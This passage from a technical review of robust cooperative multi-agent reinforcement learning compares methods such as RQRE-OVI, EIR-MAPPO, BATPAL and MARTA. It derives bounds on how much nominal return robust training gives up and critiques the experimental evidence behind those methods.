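A transport adversary can give probability to actions the partner never takes, but a KL adversary cannot. If the partner always hunts stag, stag is therefore worth 4 under KL at any level of risk aversion. Quantal response helps because it gives every action some probability. If the partner hunts hare just 1% of the time, a hunter with aversion 2 values stag at only 2.29 under KL.

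Gonzales and colleagues show that the transport version fits their risk-adjusted objective if the penalty is zero inside the allowed set and infinite outside it. They therefore describe strategically robust equilibria as a special case of RQRE. This special case also requires dropping the quantal response term, and the abrupt penalty violates the smoothness assumption behind their stability result.

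### The Stag Hunt experiments

Gonzales and colleagues compared RQRE-OVI with QRE-OVI, which has quantal response but no risk aversion, and with NQ-OVI, an earlier algorithm that computes a Nash equilibrium at each state. The paper's experiments and graphs reverse the formula's scale for $\tau$, so a smaller $\tau$ means a more cautious agent. The precision parameter is probably reversed as well, because under the formula the reported values of 0.05 and 0.1 would make agents act almost at random.

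The Stag Hunt takes place on a nine-by-nine grid. The agents start near the hares, and the stags are in the corners. The agents collect hares or stags, then meet to receive the payoffs above, and can do this several times in an episode.

When agents played with their training partners, the less cautious teams hunted stag and earned a total reward of nearly 60 per episode. The most cautious teams settled on hare and earned about 20. A stag meeting gives the team only twice the reward of a hare meeting, so the threefold gap means the most cautious teams also completed fewer meetings, even though hares are easier to reach. Teams trained with QRE-OVI and NQ-OVI also mostly hunted stag, and their returns fell between these two totals.

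The researchers then replaced the partner's action, with probability $\delta$, by a fixed one, such as a move in one set direction. They report retention, $R(\delta)/R(0)$, the return with the disturbed partner divided by the return with the normal one. The most cautious agents had high retention at every $\delta$ tested, while agents that relied on hunting stag lost a large share of their return.

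But retention is a ratio, so a policy can score well on it even if its return is low. A team that earns 20 and retains 90% is left with 18, while a team that earns 60 and retains 40% is left with 24. The appendix also plots the returns themselves, which are the better guide to robust performance.

### The Overcooked experiments

In Overcooked, two cooks in a cramped kitchen must put three onions in a pot, collect the soup on a plate and deliver it, without getting in each other's way. Caution did little to reduce returns when agents played with their usual partners. QRE-OVI and all versions of RQRE-OVI reached similar returns, while NQ-OVI learned more slowly and ended up somewhat lower. Unlike the Stag Hunt, the game offers no safe way to earn a comparable reward alone, which may be why caution did not lead the agents to abandon cooperation.

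Because these agents had similar starting returns, retention is a more informative way to compare them. When the partner's action was replaced 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return. The less cautious RQRE-OVI agents kept less than 40%, as did QRE-OVI and NQ-OVI. According to the appendix, all experiments used a single training seed, although the caption for the training curves refers to five. The researchers averaged results over 200 test episodes, but this does not show how much the results would vary if they trained the agents again.

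Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents that were trained by different algorithms and had never played together. RQRE-OVI agents almost always earned at least as much as their partners, and moderately risk-averse ones earned two to three times as much as NQ-OVI partners. QRE-OVI did about as well as NQ-OVI, so they attribute the advantage to risk aversion rather than quantal response.

Both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so the difference in their rewards must come from the extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot. An agent can earn more than its partner by doing more of these steps, even if the pair delivers no more soup. The pair's total deliveries would be a better test of whether cautious agents cooperate well with unfamiliar partners.

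## How much performance is lost when nothing goes wrong

In the Stag Hunt, the most cautious teams earned about a third as much as less cautious ones, whereas in Overcooked caution hardly lowered returns. Reported results for other methods vary just as widely, from no loss under normal conditions to a loss of more than half. For a team with one shared reward, two short arguments put an upper bound on this loss.

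### A limit from the worst case

Let $V_P(\pi)$ be the return of team policy $\pi$ in environment $P$, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be an uncertainty set that contains the nominal environment $P_0$. The ordinary optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises $V_{P_0}$. The robust policy $\pi_R$ maximises the worst return over $\mathcal{U}$. Then

$$V_{P_0}(\pi_R) \;\ge\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V_P(\pi_R) \;\ge\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V_P(\pi^*)$$

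The first inequality holds because $P_0$ is in the set, and the second because no policy has a better worst case than $\pi_R$. Subtracting both ends from $V_{P_0}(\pi^*)$ gives

$$V_{P_0}(\pi^*) - V_{P_0}(\pi_R) \;\le\; V_{P_0}(\pi^*) - \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V_P(\pi^*)$$

The nominal performance lost through robust training is at most what the ordinary optimal policy would lose in the worst case. Robust training can therefore greatly reduce nominal performance only where the ordinary policy is highly vulnerable to worst-case conditions.

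In the two-agent game with a KL uncertainty set of radius 0.2, the ordinary team takes the risky option, which is worth 0.90 nominally and 0.67 in the worst case. The difference, 0.23, is the most nominal performance a robust team could lose. Switching to the safe option actually lowers nominal performance by 0.06.

The loss can also come close to the limit. Suppose the ordinary policy scores 10 normally and 2 in the worst case, while another policy scores 2.1 in every environment. Max-min training selects the second policy, which loses 7.9 in nominal performance to gain 0.1 in the worst case. Maximising the sum of nominal and worst-case performance would rule out this trade, because the nominal loss could not exceed the worst-case gain. The theory behind MIR3 starts from such an objective, but the algorithm maximises a different one, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

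The limit on the loss of nominal performance can be very loose even when the disturbance at each step is small, because disturbances accumulate. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a team that earns 1 per step has a return of 100. If an adversary can send it to a state without further reward with probability $\rho$ at each step, its return falls to $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$. The limit is then 9.0 for $\rho = 0.001$, 49.7 for $\rho = 0.01$ and 90.8 for $\rho = 0.1$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no total-variation set of radius $\rho$ allows a larger drop in return.

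The argument also covers attacks on observations or actions, provided the attacker may choose to do nothing. It assumes perfect optimisation, and if training ends with a worst-case return $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, the limit grows by $\varepsilon$.

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, prove a related result for attacks that are milder than the worst case. They note that policies trained against a worst-case adversary are typically suboptimal when every agent cooperates. Their method, BATPAL, sorts attacks on one agent into $K$ levels by how much they would reduce the return of an ordinary team. A policy trained for level $k$ falls short of the best response to any attack in that level by at most

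$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{max} - V_{min})$$

where $V_{max}$ is the ordinary team's return without an attack and $V_{min}$ is its return under the worst one. If these are 100 and 20, a single level gives a limit of 80, while the mildest of four levels gives a limit of 20. The proof assumes that agents see the full state, and it concerns a policy trained for a known level. A deployed BATPAL team has to infer the level from what it observes, so it may do worse.

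### A limit from the size of the penalty

Regularised training maximises the return minus $\lambda C(\pi)$, where $C(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of a per-step penalty $\Omega$. The regularised policy $\pi_\lambda$ scores at least as well on this objective as $\pi^*$ does:

$$V(\pi_\lambda) - \lambda C(\pi_\lambda) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - \lambda C(\pi^*)$$

Rearranging gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(C(\pi^*) - C(\pi_\lambda)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda\,(\Omega_{max} - \Omega_{min})}{1-\gamma}$$

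For an entropy bonus, the penalty is negative entropy. The joint policy entropy of four agents with five actions each ranges from 0 to $4\log 5 \approx 6.44$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, nominal return falls by at most $0.01 \times 6.44/(1 - 0.99) \approx 6.4$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is 6.4 out of a maximum return of 100.

A team can lose almost this much if it must commit at the start to one of two jobs. The first gives a reward of 1 per step, but only when the agents take one exact joint action, and otherwise gives nothing. The second gives 0.94 per step whatever the agents do, so they can act completely at random and collect an entropy bonus of 0.064 per step, for a total of 1.004. The team therefore chooses the second job and loses 6 of the 100 in reward it could have received.

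The loss is much smaller when actions affect only the current reward and that reward is the sum of separate contributions from each agent. An agent with five actions then loses at most about $0.72\lambda$ per step, or 2.9 out of 100 for a team of four. The loss is small because choosing at random between nearly equal actions makes little difference, and the agent rarely picks an action much worse than the best one.

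The same calculation bounds how much nominal return MIR3 would lose if it penalised the exact mutual information. On the map with four marines against three, each agent has nine actions, so the agents' mutual information sums to at most $4\log 9 \approx 8.8$. At $\lambda = 5\times10^{-4}$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 0.44, while a winning team's return is close to 20. Doubling $\lambda$ would raise the bound only to 0.88, so if performance collapses there, the exact penalty cannot be the cause. The cause could be unstable training or the CLUB estimate, which can greatly exceed the true mutual information.

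ERNIE's KL penalty has no such limit, because the divergence between two action distributions can be infinite. Where the best policy switches abruptly between actions, even a small coefficient could therefore substantially reduce nominal performance.

### Agents with different goals

Both arguments compare the chosen policy with $\pi^*$ on a single objective that the whole team maximises. In an equilibrium among agents with different goals, each agent maximises its own objective given what the others do, so a small change in one agent's incentives can alter everyone's behaviour.

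Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, it gets 9.9 and the other gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because defecting would lower an agent's payoff from 10 to 9.9.

Now suppose the payoff for cooperating may be up to 0.2 lower. In the worst case, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 9.8, so defecting is better, as it also is against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only robust equilibrium, and each agent's nominal payoff falls from 10 to 1. The worst-case argument would have limited the loss to 0.2, the most that two cooperators could each lose to the disturbance. A penalty of 0.2 for cooperating has the same effect, so the penalty limit doesn't hold either.

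Even with a shared reward, training can stop at an equilibrium that is not the team's best. The two robots earn 1 instead of 10 if both pass the obstacle on the right, and neither gains by switching sides alone. Han, Su and colleagues (2022) show in *What Is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* that optimal policies and robust Nash equilibria do not always exist when an adversary perturbs the states that agents observe, so there may be no equilibrium to compare.

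Gonzales and colleagues use "price" for a different quantity when they describe the larger regret bound of entropy-regularised learning as "the price of uniqueness and Lipschitz stability". This bound is a guarantee on learning, not a measure of the reward a trained team receives in normal conditions.

### Nominal and robust performance across 82,620 experiments

The limits assume perfect optimisation, which deep multi-agent training does not achieve. The largest set of measurements comes from an October 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues, which used about 230,000 GPU hours.

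They trained teams on 18 tasks with three algorithms: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO designed for agents that differ from one another. Six tasks involved robot hands that push, stack or catch objects, six involved small groups of quadrotors, and three involved traffic. In the other three, solar inverters had to keep the voltage steady in a power network with 6, 22 or 38 agents. Starting from default settings, they changed one of 15 hyperparameters at a time, such as the learning rate or the size of the neural network.

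The total of 82,620 experiments counts every evaluation separately. It comes from 3,060 trained teams (18 tasks × 34 configurations × 5 random seeds), each tested under 27 conditions. One condition was unperturbed. Thirteen were used to measure performance under a perturbation: six kinds of disturbance to observations, six to actions, and one to the environment. Observation noise had a size of 0.1 when it affected every agent and 0.2 when it affected only one.

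The other thirteen measured what the study calls resilience, which is how well a team performs when a new episode starts from the state a perturbation left it in and continues without further disturbance. A team can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In one quadrotor task, a policy coped with more and larger obstacles but overshot the goal when an episode began close to it.

Teams with higher nominal performance were generally more robust as well, but this link weakened as perturbations became more damaging (the correlation between damage and the strength of the link had a magnitude of 0.85). For changes to the environment, the correlation between nominal and robust performance was above 0.88. Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that maximising nominal performance is enough for mild disturbances, but that severe ones need dedicated methods.

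This does not show that robustness is free. Consider four teams:

| Team | Nominal performance | Robust performance |
|---|---|---|
| Badly tuned, ordinary training | 4 | 1 |
| Badly tuned, robust training | 3 | 3 |
| Well tuned, ordinary training | 10 | 6 |
| Well tuned, robust training | 9 | 8 |

Nominal and robust performance have a correlation of 0.85 across the four teams, but robust training lowers nominal performance by 1 at either level of tuning. The correlation can hide this trade-off because competent teams do better on both measures than incompetent ones.

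### Robustness to one disturbance and not another

A team that withstood one kind of perturbation often failed under another. Li, Mao and colleagues compared robustness scores for every pair of perturbations. Scores correlated less between kinds (observations, actions and environment) than within a kind, and less between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents than within either group. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers call these categories "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that the correlations are lower.

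No algorithm was significantly more robust overall, but MADDPG handled disturbed actions better, while MAPPO and HAPPO handled disturbed observations better. MADDPG adds noise to its actions throughout training, so its agents learn to act despite imperfect execution. The researchers attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to a value network that receives information from all agents during training, but this explanation is weak because MADDPG also has such a network.

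These results limit what we can conclude from a single robustness figure. A method may give up nominal performance for protection against false observations and still perform no better when a motor jams.

### Gains from tuning alone

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter affected performance more than changing the algorithm. Three choices generally helped both nominal and robust performance:

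- a higher learning rate for the value network than for the policy
- Leaky ReLU, an activation function that keeps a small gradient for negative inputs
- saving the best version of a team seen during training instead of the last

Several standard techniques did harm on average, including sharing one network among all agents and using generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines rewards and value estimates over many steps to judge an action. In extra tests with MAPPO on common benchmarks, the effects depended heavily on the task. Without a shared network, the score fell from 18.6 to 11.6 on one StarCraft map but rose from 12,256 to 17,261 for a simulated four-legged robot. Without GAE, the score for a simulated running robot fell from 19,273 to 6,629.

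Choosing the best settings for each task raised average nominal performance by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. Applying the same settings to ERNIE raised these measures by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. None of these gains required changing the robustness penalty.

The gains for the ordinary algorithms are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the settings that maximised the sum of nominal performance, robustness and resilience, then reported the improvement in those same scores. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select lucky runs. The rule for saving the best version of a team also used performance under the test perturbations, which a designer may not know in advance. ERNIE's gains are less exposed to this problem because the researchers chose the settings using the ordinary algorithms, though on the same tasks.

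The published averages compare tuned ERNIE with untuned ERNIE. Measuring how much nominal performance ERNIE loses would require comparing tuned ERNIE with an equally well tuned ordinary team. The study also covers only methods that adjust policies directly, so its recommendations may not carry over to QMIX and other value factorisation methods.

### The methods side by side

The table gives one result for each main method. Positive numbers mean an improvement over the baseline in that method's own test. The units differ between rows, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods.

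| Method | Nominal change | Robust change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROM-Q | Slightly lower | Best under every attack | Two computers sharing tasks |
| ERNIE with COMA | +15.6 | +10.7 | Traffic lights, heavy sensor noise |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | −0.8 points | +75.0 points | Path finding, worst of 21 attacks |
| MIR3 | No loss reported in simulation | +14.29% over the best robust baseline | Ten real robots, one of them adversarial |
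| Norm penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.106 | +0.024 | Matrix game, calculated |
| KL uncertainty set, radius 0.2 | −0.06 | About +0.05 | Two-agent game, calculated |
| DrIGM with VDN and TV | No tabulated figure | +0.187 | Heating and cooling, Tucson to New York |
| DMIX | +0.7 to +52.9 points | No test | Five StarCraft battles, against QMIX |
| RiskQ | Higher | Higher | StarCraft, one unit random half the time |
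| DRE-MARL | +15 | +52 | Three agents with noisy rewards, against MADDPG |
| RQRE-OVI | About 0 | Kept 60–80% of return instead of under 40% | Overcooked, partner disturbed 30% of the time |

Robust performance equals nominal performance minus the damage from the perturbation. A method can therefore improve robust performance by raising nominal performance or by reducing the damage. ERNIE's robust gain in the table comes entirely from higher nominal performance, whereas DRE-MARL also reduced the damage, by 37. Qu and colleagues give no nominal figures in their tables, so the two effects are hard to separate for DrIGM.

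Ahmed's path-finding experiments come closest to a fair comparison of several defences, because they used the same script to evaluate all of them. The 75-point gain under the worst attack is also large compared with the variation between training seeds, which was about 6 points for Adv-PPO with MACER.

Ahmed also tested two defences that smooth a policy after its main training. They had the largest certified radius, which is the size of observation change that provably cannot alter the chosen action. One reached 0.207, against 0.141 for Adv-PPO with MACER. Yet both fell below 60% without any attack. A certified radius applies to one decision at a time and does not measure whether that decision was good.

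### Why published answers differ

The drop that an experiment measures is the difference between two imperfectly trained policies. It has three parts:

$$\text{measured drop} = c + g_R - g_0$$

Here $c$ is the loss in nominal performance from using a perfectly optimised robust policy. $g_R$ is how far the trained robust policy's nominal performance falls below that of the perfectly optimised one, and $g_0$ is how far the ordinary baseline falls below the best achievable nominal performance. Two properly run experiments can report opposite results because these three terms differ between them.

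**Weak penalties.** A small disturbance in training usually keeps $c$ small, and researchers often choose the disturbance with that in mind. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* reports that, in its StarCraft comparisons, M3DDPG could not learn to cooperate when its perturbations were large. The paper therefore uses the largest perturbation that still allowed the team to learn, with a step size of 0.003 in StarCraft and 0.001 for the gathering robots. A low nominal cost for M3DDPG in these tests is partly a result of that choice.

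The preprint says that such defences are too conservative when they assume large deviations and give too little protection when they assume small ones.

Training against stronger attacks does not always make a team more robust. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varied how many agents each training attack hit. On one StarCraft map, attacking three agents produced the most robust team, and attacking four made learning worse. On another map, attacking four was best.

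A win rate near 100% hardly moves when a team gets slightly worse. If a loss of skill halves the odds of winning, a team that wins 50% of its battles drops to 33%, but a team that wins 99% drops only to 98%. The extra units in the MIR3 tests push win rates towards 100%, where small losses of skill are hard to detect.

Small test samples make losses harder to detect. In Ahmed's test without attacks, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points even if the robots succeed or fail independently, so a true loss of 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

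Uneven tuning can distort these comparisons, because the gains from tuning are larger than many reported losses in nominal performance. Suppose a robust method has no effect on nominal performance, and good settings raise any team's score by 52.6%, the average gain that Li, Mao and colleagues found. The robust method would appear to lose 34% if only the baseline were tuned, and to gain 53% if only the robust method were tuned. Researchers tend to spend more effort tuning their own method, which makes them more likely to report no loss.

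If a penalty stabilises learning, $g_R$ can be smaller than $g_0$ by more than $c$, which makes the measured drop negative. ERNIE's lead over plain COMA without noise is an example. Such a result is real and useful, but it may disappear if the baseline is tuned better.

An adversary can have the opposite effect and make training worse. In the single-robot experiments of Li, Lv and colleagues, $c$ was zero in theory, so the whole loss of 32% to 72% came from training falling short. Kazari and Dán give two further reasons for such shortfalls. Gradient methods can settle on a poor local equilibrium between team and adversary, and agents can overfit to the one adversary they train against.

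More varied adversaries may reduce this problem. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an adversary to lower the team's reward while acting as randomly as possible. A second component turns the adversary's choices into false observations. The paper reports strong performance in StarCraft and simulated driving, both with and without perturbations.

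Defences that alter observations during deployment can also lower performance by distorting those observations. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for single agents, found that several defences lowered performance more than the attacks they were meant to stop. In a highway driving task, one type of agent was largely robust without any defence, but two defences substantially reduced its performance by distorting its observations. If the attacks in the benchmark were close to the worst case, the worst-case limit implies that an optimal robust policy would have lost almost no performance in this task. In a moon-landing task, where attacks did great harm, defences based on smoothing helped.

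In some tasks, safe policies have much lower returns in normal conditions, so $c$ is large however well the agents train. A hunter who must allow for an unreliable partner has to settle for hare. ROM-Q's computers lose reward by processing tasks early, whether or not an attack comes. In other tasks, one policy is best both in normal conditions and in the worst case, so $c$ is zero. In the two-agent game, the risky option is best in both for most total-variation sets that allow any next state, and Overcooked may be similar.

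## Choosing how much protection to train for

Where cautious policies earn less in normal conditions, a designer must decide how much nominal performance to give up. In the earlier example, the ordinary policy earns 10 normally and 2 after a shift, while the cautious one earns 9 and 7. The cautious policy does better on average once the probability $p$ of the shift exceeds 1/6. In general, the break-even probability is $c/(c+g)$, where $c$ is the reward given up in normal conditions and $g$ is the reward gained under the shift.

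Comparing each robust policy only with the ordinary policy can lead to too much caution. Suppose a third policy earns 8 in normal conditions and 7.5 under the shift. It beats the ordinary policy once the shift affects more than 27% of deployments. But it beats the 9/7 policy only above 67%, because it earns 1 less in normal conditions and only 0.5 more under the shift.

The threshold also depends on how much performance under the shift matters. If each point of return under the shift counts three times as much as a point in normal conditions, the 9/7 policy is worth choosing when the probability of the shift is above 1/16.

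### Estimating the shift

Some settings correspond to quantities a designer can measure. The perturbation size $\epsilon$ in a smoothness penalty can come from a sensor's stated error. A designer who expects failures to be at most four times as frequent as in the simulator could set the CVaR level to $\alpha = 0.25$. The coefficient $\lambda$ in ERNIE or MIR3 doesn't correspond to any such quantity, and its suitable value depends on the scale of the rewards.

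In theory, Qu and colleagues recommend setting the radius $\rho$ from an advance estimate of the model's error. Such estimates can be rough. Suppose a robot never slips in the simulator but slips in 3 of 100 real moves. The observed shift is 0.03 in total variation, but 100 trials are too few to rule out a true slip rate of 8.5%. With a contamination set and $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the radius from 0.03 to 0.085 shortens the effective horizon from 25 steps to 11.

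### Validating on milder shifts

Qu and colleagues chose $\rho$ using two of their test cities, Tampa and Honolulu. Tuning on test cities can make a method look better than it is. Suppose five values of $\rho$ are equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.04. The highest of the five scores will be 0.047 too high on average. If the same runs also serve as the test, this error is counted as a gain from robustness.

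A fresh test removes that error, but the robust teams still have a tuning advantage. With a contamination set, choosing $\rho$ amounts to choosing the discount factor, so only the robust teams had their discount factor tuned on shifted climates. That advantage can carry over even to New York. Tuning both kinds of team on the same validation cities would be fairer.

Validation also favours protection against the kinds of shift it includes. Mguni and colleagues report the version of each team with the highest average return under the malfunctions used for evaluation, so their scores apply only when a designer can test teams in advance against the faults that will occur. Since robustness to one kind of perturbation often doesn't carry over to another, a stricter test would exclude one kind entirely from validation.

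### Fixing the nominal cost in advance

A designer who cannot estimate how likely the shift is can instead limit the loss of nominal return and choose the strongest protection within that limit. The limit may exclude good policies. If the team must keep 95% of its ordinary return of 10, the 9/7 policy is excluded even if the shift is common, because its ordinary return of 9 is below 9.5.

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) applied a strict version of this rule. During training, they saved a new version of their team only if it was more robust and its reward without an attack had not fallen, which helps explain why their method shows no loss of nominal performance. As in the MIR3 tests, they limited M3DDPG to the largest perturbation that still allowed full cooperation.

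The adjustable penalty of Andam and colleagues does the reverse. It limits the estimated loss under attack and lets the nominal cost vary.

### Varying protection over time and between states

*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts a single agent on a small uncertainty set and increases the set's radius only after the agent has made enough progress. Ahmed's path-finding robots similarly learn the task before their smoothness penalty grows. A schedule can prevent training from failing under a large radius, but someone still has to choose the final radius.

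Mguni and colleagues vary protection between states. In their method, MARTA, the Switcher pays a cost $c$ each time it makes an agent malfunction, and it learns to maximise

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + c\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{malfunction at } t\}\big)\Big]$$

A malfunction is worthwhile for the Switcher only if it lowers the team's expected return by more than $c$. Suppose a stalled car lowers the expected return by 8 at a junction and by 0.5 on an empty road. With $c = 1$, the team practises stalls only at the junction. As $c$ approaches zero, malfunctions become worthwhile everywhere and the team becomes cautious everywhere. Because $c$ has the same units as the reward, it is easier to interpret than most penalty coefficients. A variant replaces $c$ with a fixed budget of malfunctions.

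In a simulated traffic task, the Switcher concentrated on junctions and on where cars enter or leave. Adding MARTA to QMIX raised the return under malfunctions by 11.1% in that task, 44.6% in a foraging task, and 114.9% and 9.3% on two StarCraft maps, with three training seeds. In a game of tag, random malfunctions worked much less well than chosen ones. All these gains are for teams with malfunctions, so they do not measure the nominal cost.

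### Becoming cautious only when a teammate seems faulty

A team could avoid most of the nominal cost if it became cautious only when something went wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues model this as a Bayesian game, in which players are uncertain about one another's types. At the start of each episode, chance either leaves all agents cooperative or hands one of them to an adversary, and this type $\theta$ then stays the same until the end. Each agent updates its belief about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule after each new observation $o_{t+1}$:

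$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; b_t(\theta)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, \theta)$$

In training, there is a 50% chance of having no adversary. Otherwise, one of the $N$ agents is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the one. With four agents, each has a 12.5% chance of being faulty. Suppose a teammate makes an odd move that a faulty agent would make 60% of the time and a competent one 10% of the time. Each such move multiplies the odds that the teammate is faulty by six.

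| Odd moves in a row | Belief, starting from 12.5% | Belief, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 46% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 84% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 97% | 18% |

The break-even calculation applies here with the current belief in place of $p$. An agent choosing between the 10/2 and 9/7 policies should switch to the cautious 9/7 policy once its belief exceeds 1/6. Its belief passes that threshold after one odd move with the higher starting belief and after three with the lower one. The starting belief therefore also sets the amount of protection, and 50% is far above the failure rate of most real machines.

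Exact updating requires the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent does not have. The algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, instead trains a recurrent network to estimate the type from the agent's history, using the true type from the simulator as the label. The policy receives this estimate as an extra input. The adversary trains alongside the team, with five or ten updates for each team update, so that the team always faces a nearly optimal attack.

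Li, Guo and colleagues tested the trained teams against new adversaries in a matrix game, a foraging task and StarCraft. In all three, EIR-MAPPO came close to the best reward possible under attack and did about as well as a version that knew the true type. Without an attack, it matched ordinary MAPPO's reward. Averaged over several kinds of attack, it beat the baselines by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in the foraging task and 25.45% in StarCraft. A version without beliefs did worse, and in one recorded battle its agents mistook the adversary's advance for help and retreated, leaving a weakened teammate exposed.

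### Training against several degrees of harm

EIR-MAPPO trains agents only against an adversary that does as much damage as possible. Kazari and Dán argue that a faulty or less hostile teammate may behave differently, so each type in BATPAL specifies which agent is compromised and one of several severity levels, based on how far the attack lowers an ordinary team's return.

Training goes as follows:

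1. An ordinary team learns the task and then stays fixed as a reference.
2. For each batch of episodes, the algorithm draws a type at random.
3. The adversary for that type plays both with the team in training and with the reference team.
4. The adversary's update lowers the return of the team in training while keeping the reference team's return within the range for its level.
5. The belief network learns to predict the true type, and the team's policy learns to act on the resulting beliefs.

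The next table shows results for four severity levels, both without an attack and against an adversary called ACT. None of the teams had trained against ACT except "Known type", which was also told about it. StarCraft scores are win rates, and the others are rewards rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Task | Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO | Known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | None | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
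| | ACT | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Spreading out, 3 agents | None | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | ACT | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | None | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | ACT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents | None | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | ACT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

Without an attack, BATPAL did at least as well as MAPPO in all four tasks, although the StarCraft win rates are too close to 100% to reveal a small loss. EIR-MAPPO's reward in unattacked foraging was about 0.60, 18% below MAPPO's 0.73. The loss looks larger because the scale runs only from 0.40 to 0.74, but it still contradicts the finding of no nominal cost by Li, Guo and colleagues, who used a different foraging map.

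Kazari and Dán describe BATPAL's results as close to the best possible in many cases. Three of the four ACT results fit that description, but against another new adversary in the five-agent battle, BATPAL won 52% of the time, compared with 83% for the team that knew the adversary's type. On another map, with 11 marines, EIR-MAPPO won 51% of the time against the adversary it had trained against, compared with 29% for BATPAL.

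The effect of the number of severity levels depends on the task. In the five-agent battle, going from three levels to four raised the win rate against ACT from 16% to 72%, and a fifth level raised it to 79%. In the ten-agent battle, the number of levels made almost no difference. Training with four levels took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary MAPPO, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 times for EIR-MAPPO.

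Beliefs were essential in the five-agent battle, where the win rate against ACT fell to 33% without them and to 34% when the policy received the true type instead of an estimate. Kazari and Dán explain that the type gives an attack's severity but does not describe the attack.

### When the inference is slow or wrong

A team that relies on inference is vulnerable until it notices the fault. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that acting on beliefs is at least as good as ignoring them, but their result holds only as time goes to infinity, when the beliefs have converged to the truth, and most battles end long before that.

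An attacker might also avoid suspicion by behaving normally until a critical moment. Kazari and Dán reply that an attack which does a lot of damage should also look abnormal. They support this with a bound on the KL divergence between two policies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ for the compromised agent, which leave the reference team with returns $V_1$ and $V_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_1 \,\|\, \rho_2)\big] \ge \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2}\,|V_1 - V_2|^2$$

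The proof leaves out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound is false as printed. Suppose a team earns 1 per step until one agent makes a ruinous move, and −1 per step afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 8.3 if the agent makes that move 1% of the time and 0.5 if it does so 10% of the time. According to the bound, the average divergence must be at least 0.31, but it is actually 0.08.

Restoring the missing factor changes $(1-\gamma)^2$ to $(1-\gamma)^4$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the corrected bound guarantees a divergence of only 0.00003 per step for an attack that lowers the return from 100 to 20, compared with 0.32 under the printed bound. An attacker can do great harm with one well-timed move and leave almost no evidence beforehand.

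Faults that move between agents cause a different problem, because both methods assume that the same agent stays faulty for the whole episode. Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA, which has no explicit belief about which agent is faulty, with EIR-MAPPO in four tasks. The two did about equally well when one fixed agent malfunctioned, but MARTA did better in every task when any agent could malfunction at any step. The second test resembles MARTA's training, so it favours MARTA. Li, Guo and colleagues regard intermittent attacks as a straightforward extension of their model.

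The best reply to the objection is that a team need not be certain before it acts, since a belief of 1/6 can be enough to justify caution. How much delay it can afford depends on how common faults are. Suppose the team takes a fraction $f$ of an episode to notice a fault, and is needlessly cautious for a fraction $q$ of the time when nothing is wrong. If rewards arrive evenly, it earns $10 - q$ in normal conditions and $7 - 5f$ with a fault. On average it does better than the always-cautious 9/7 team when

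$$(1-p)(1-q) > 5pf$$

With $q = 0.1$ and faults in one episode out of six, the team must detect a fault within the first 90% of the episode. If half of all episodes have a fault, it must do so within the first 18%. The calculation does not apply to a collision in the first few steps, because later caution cannot undo it.
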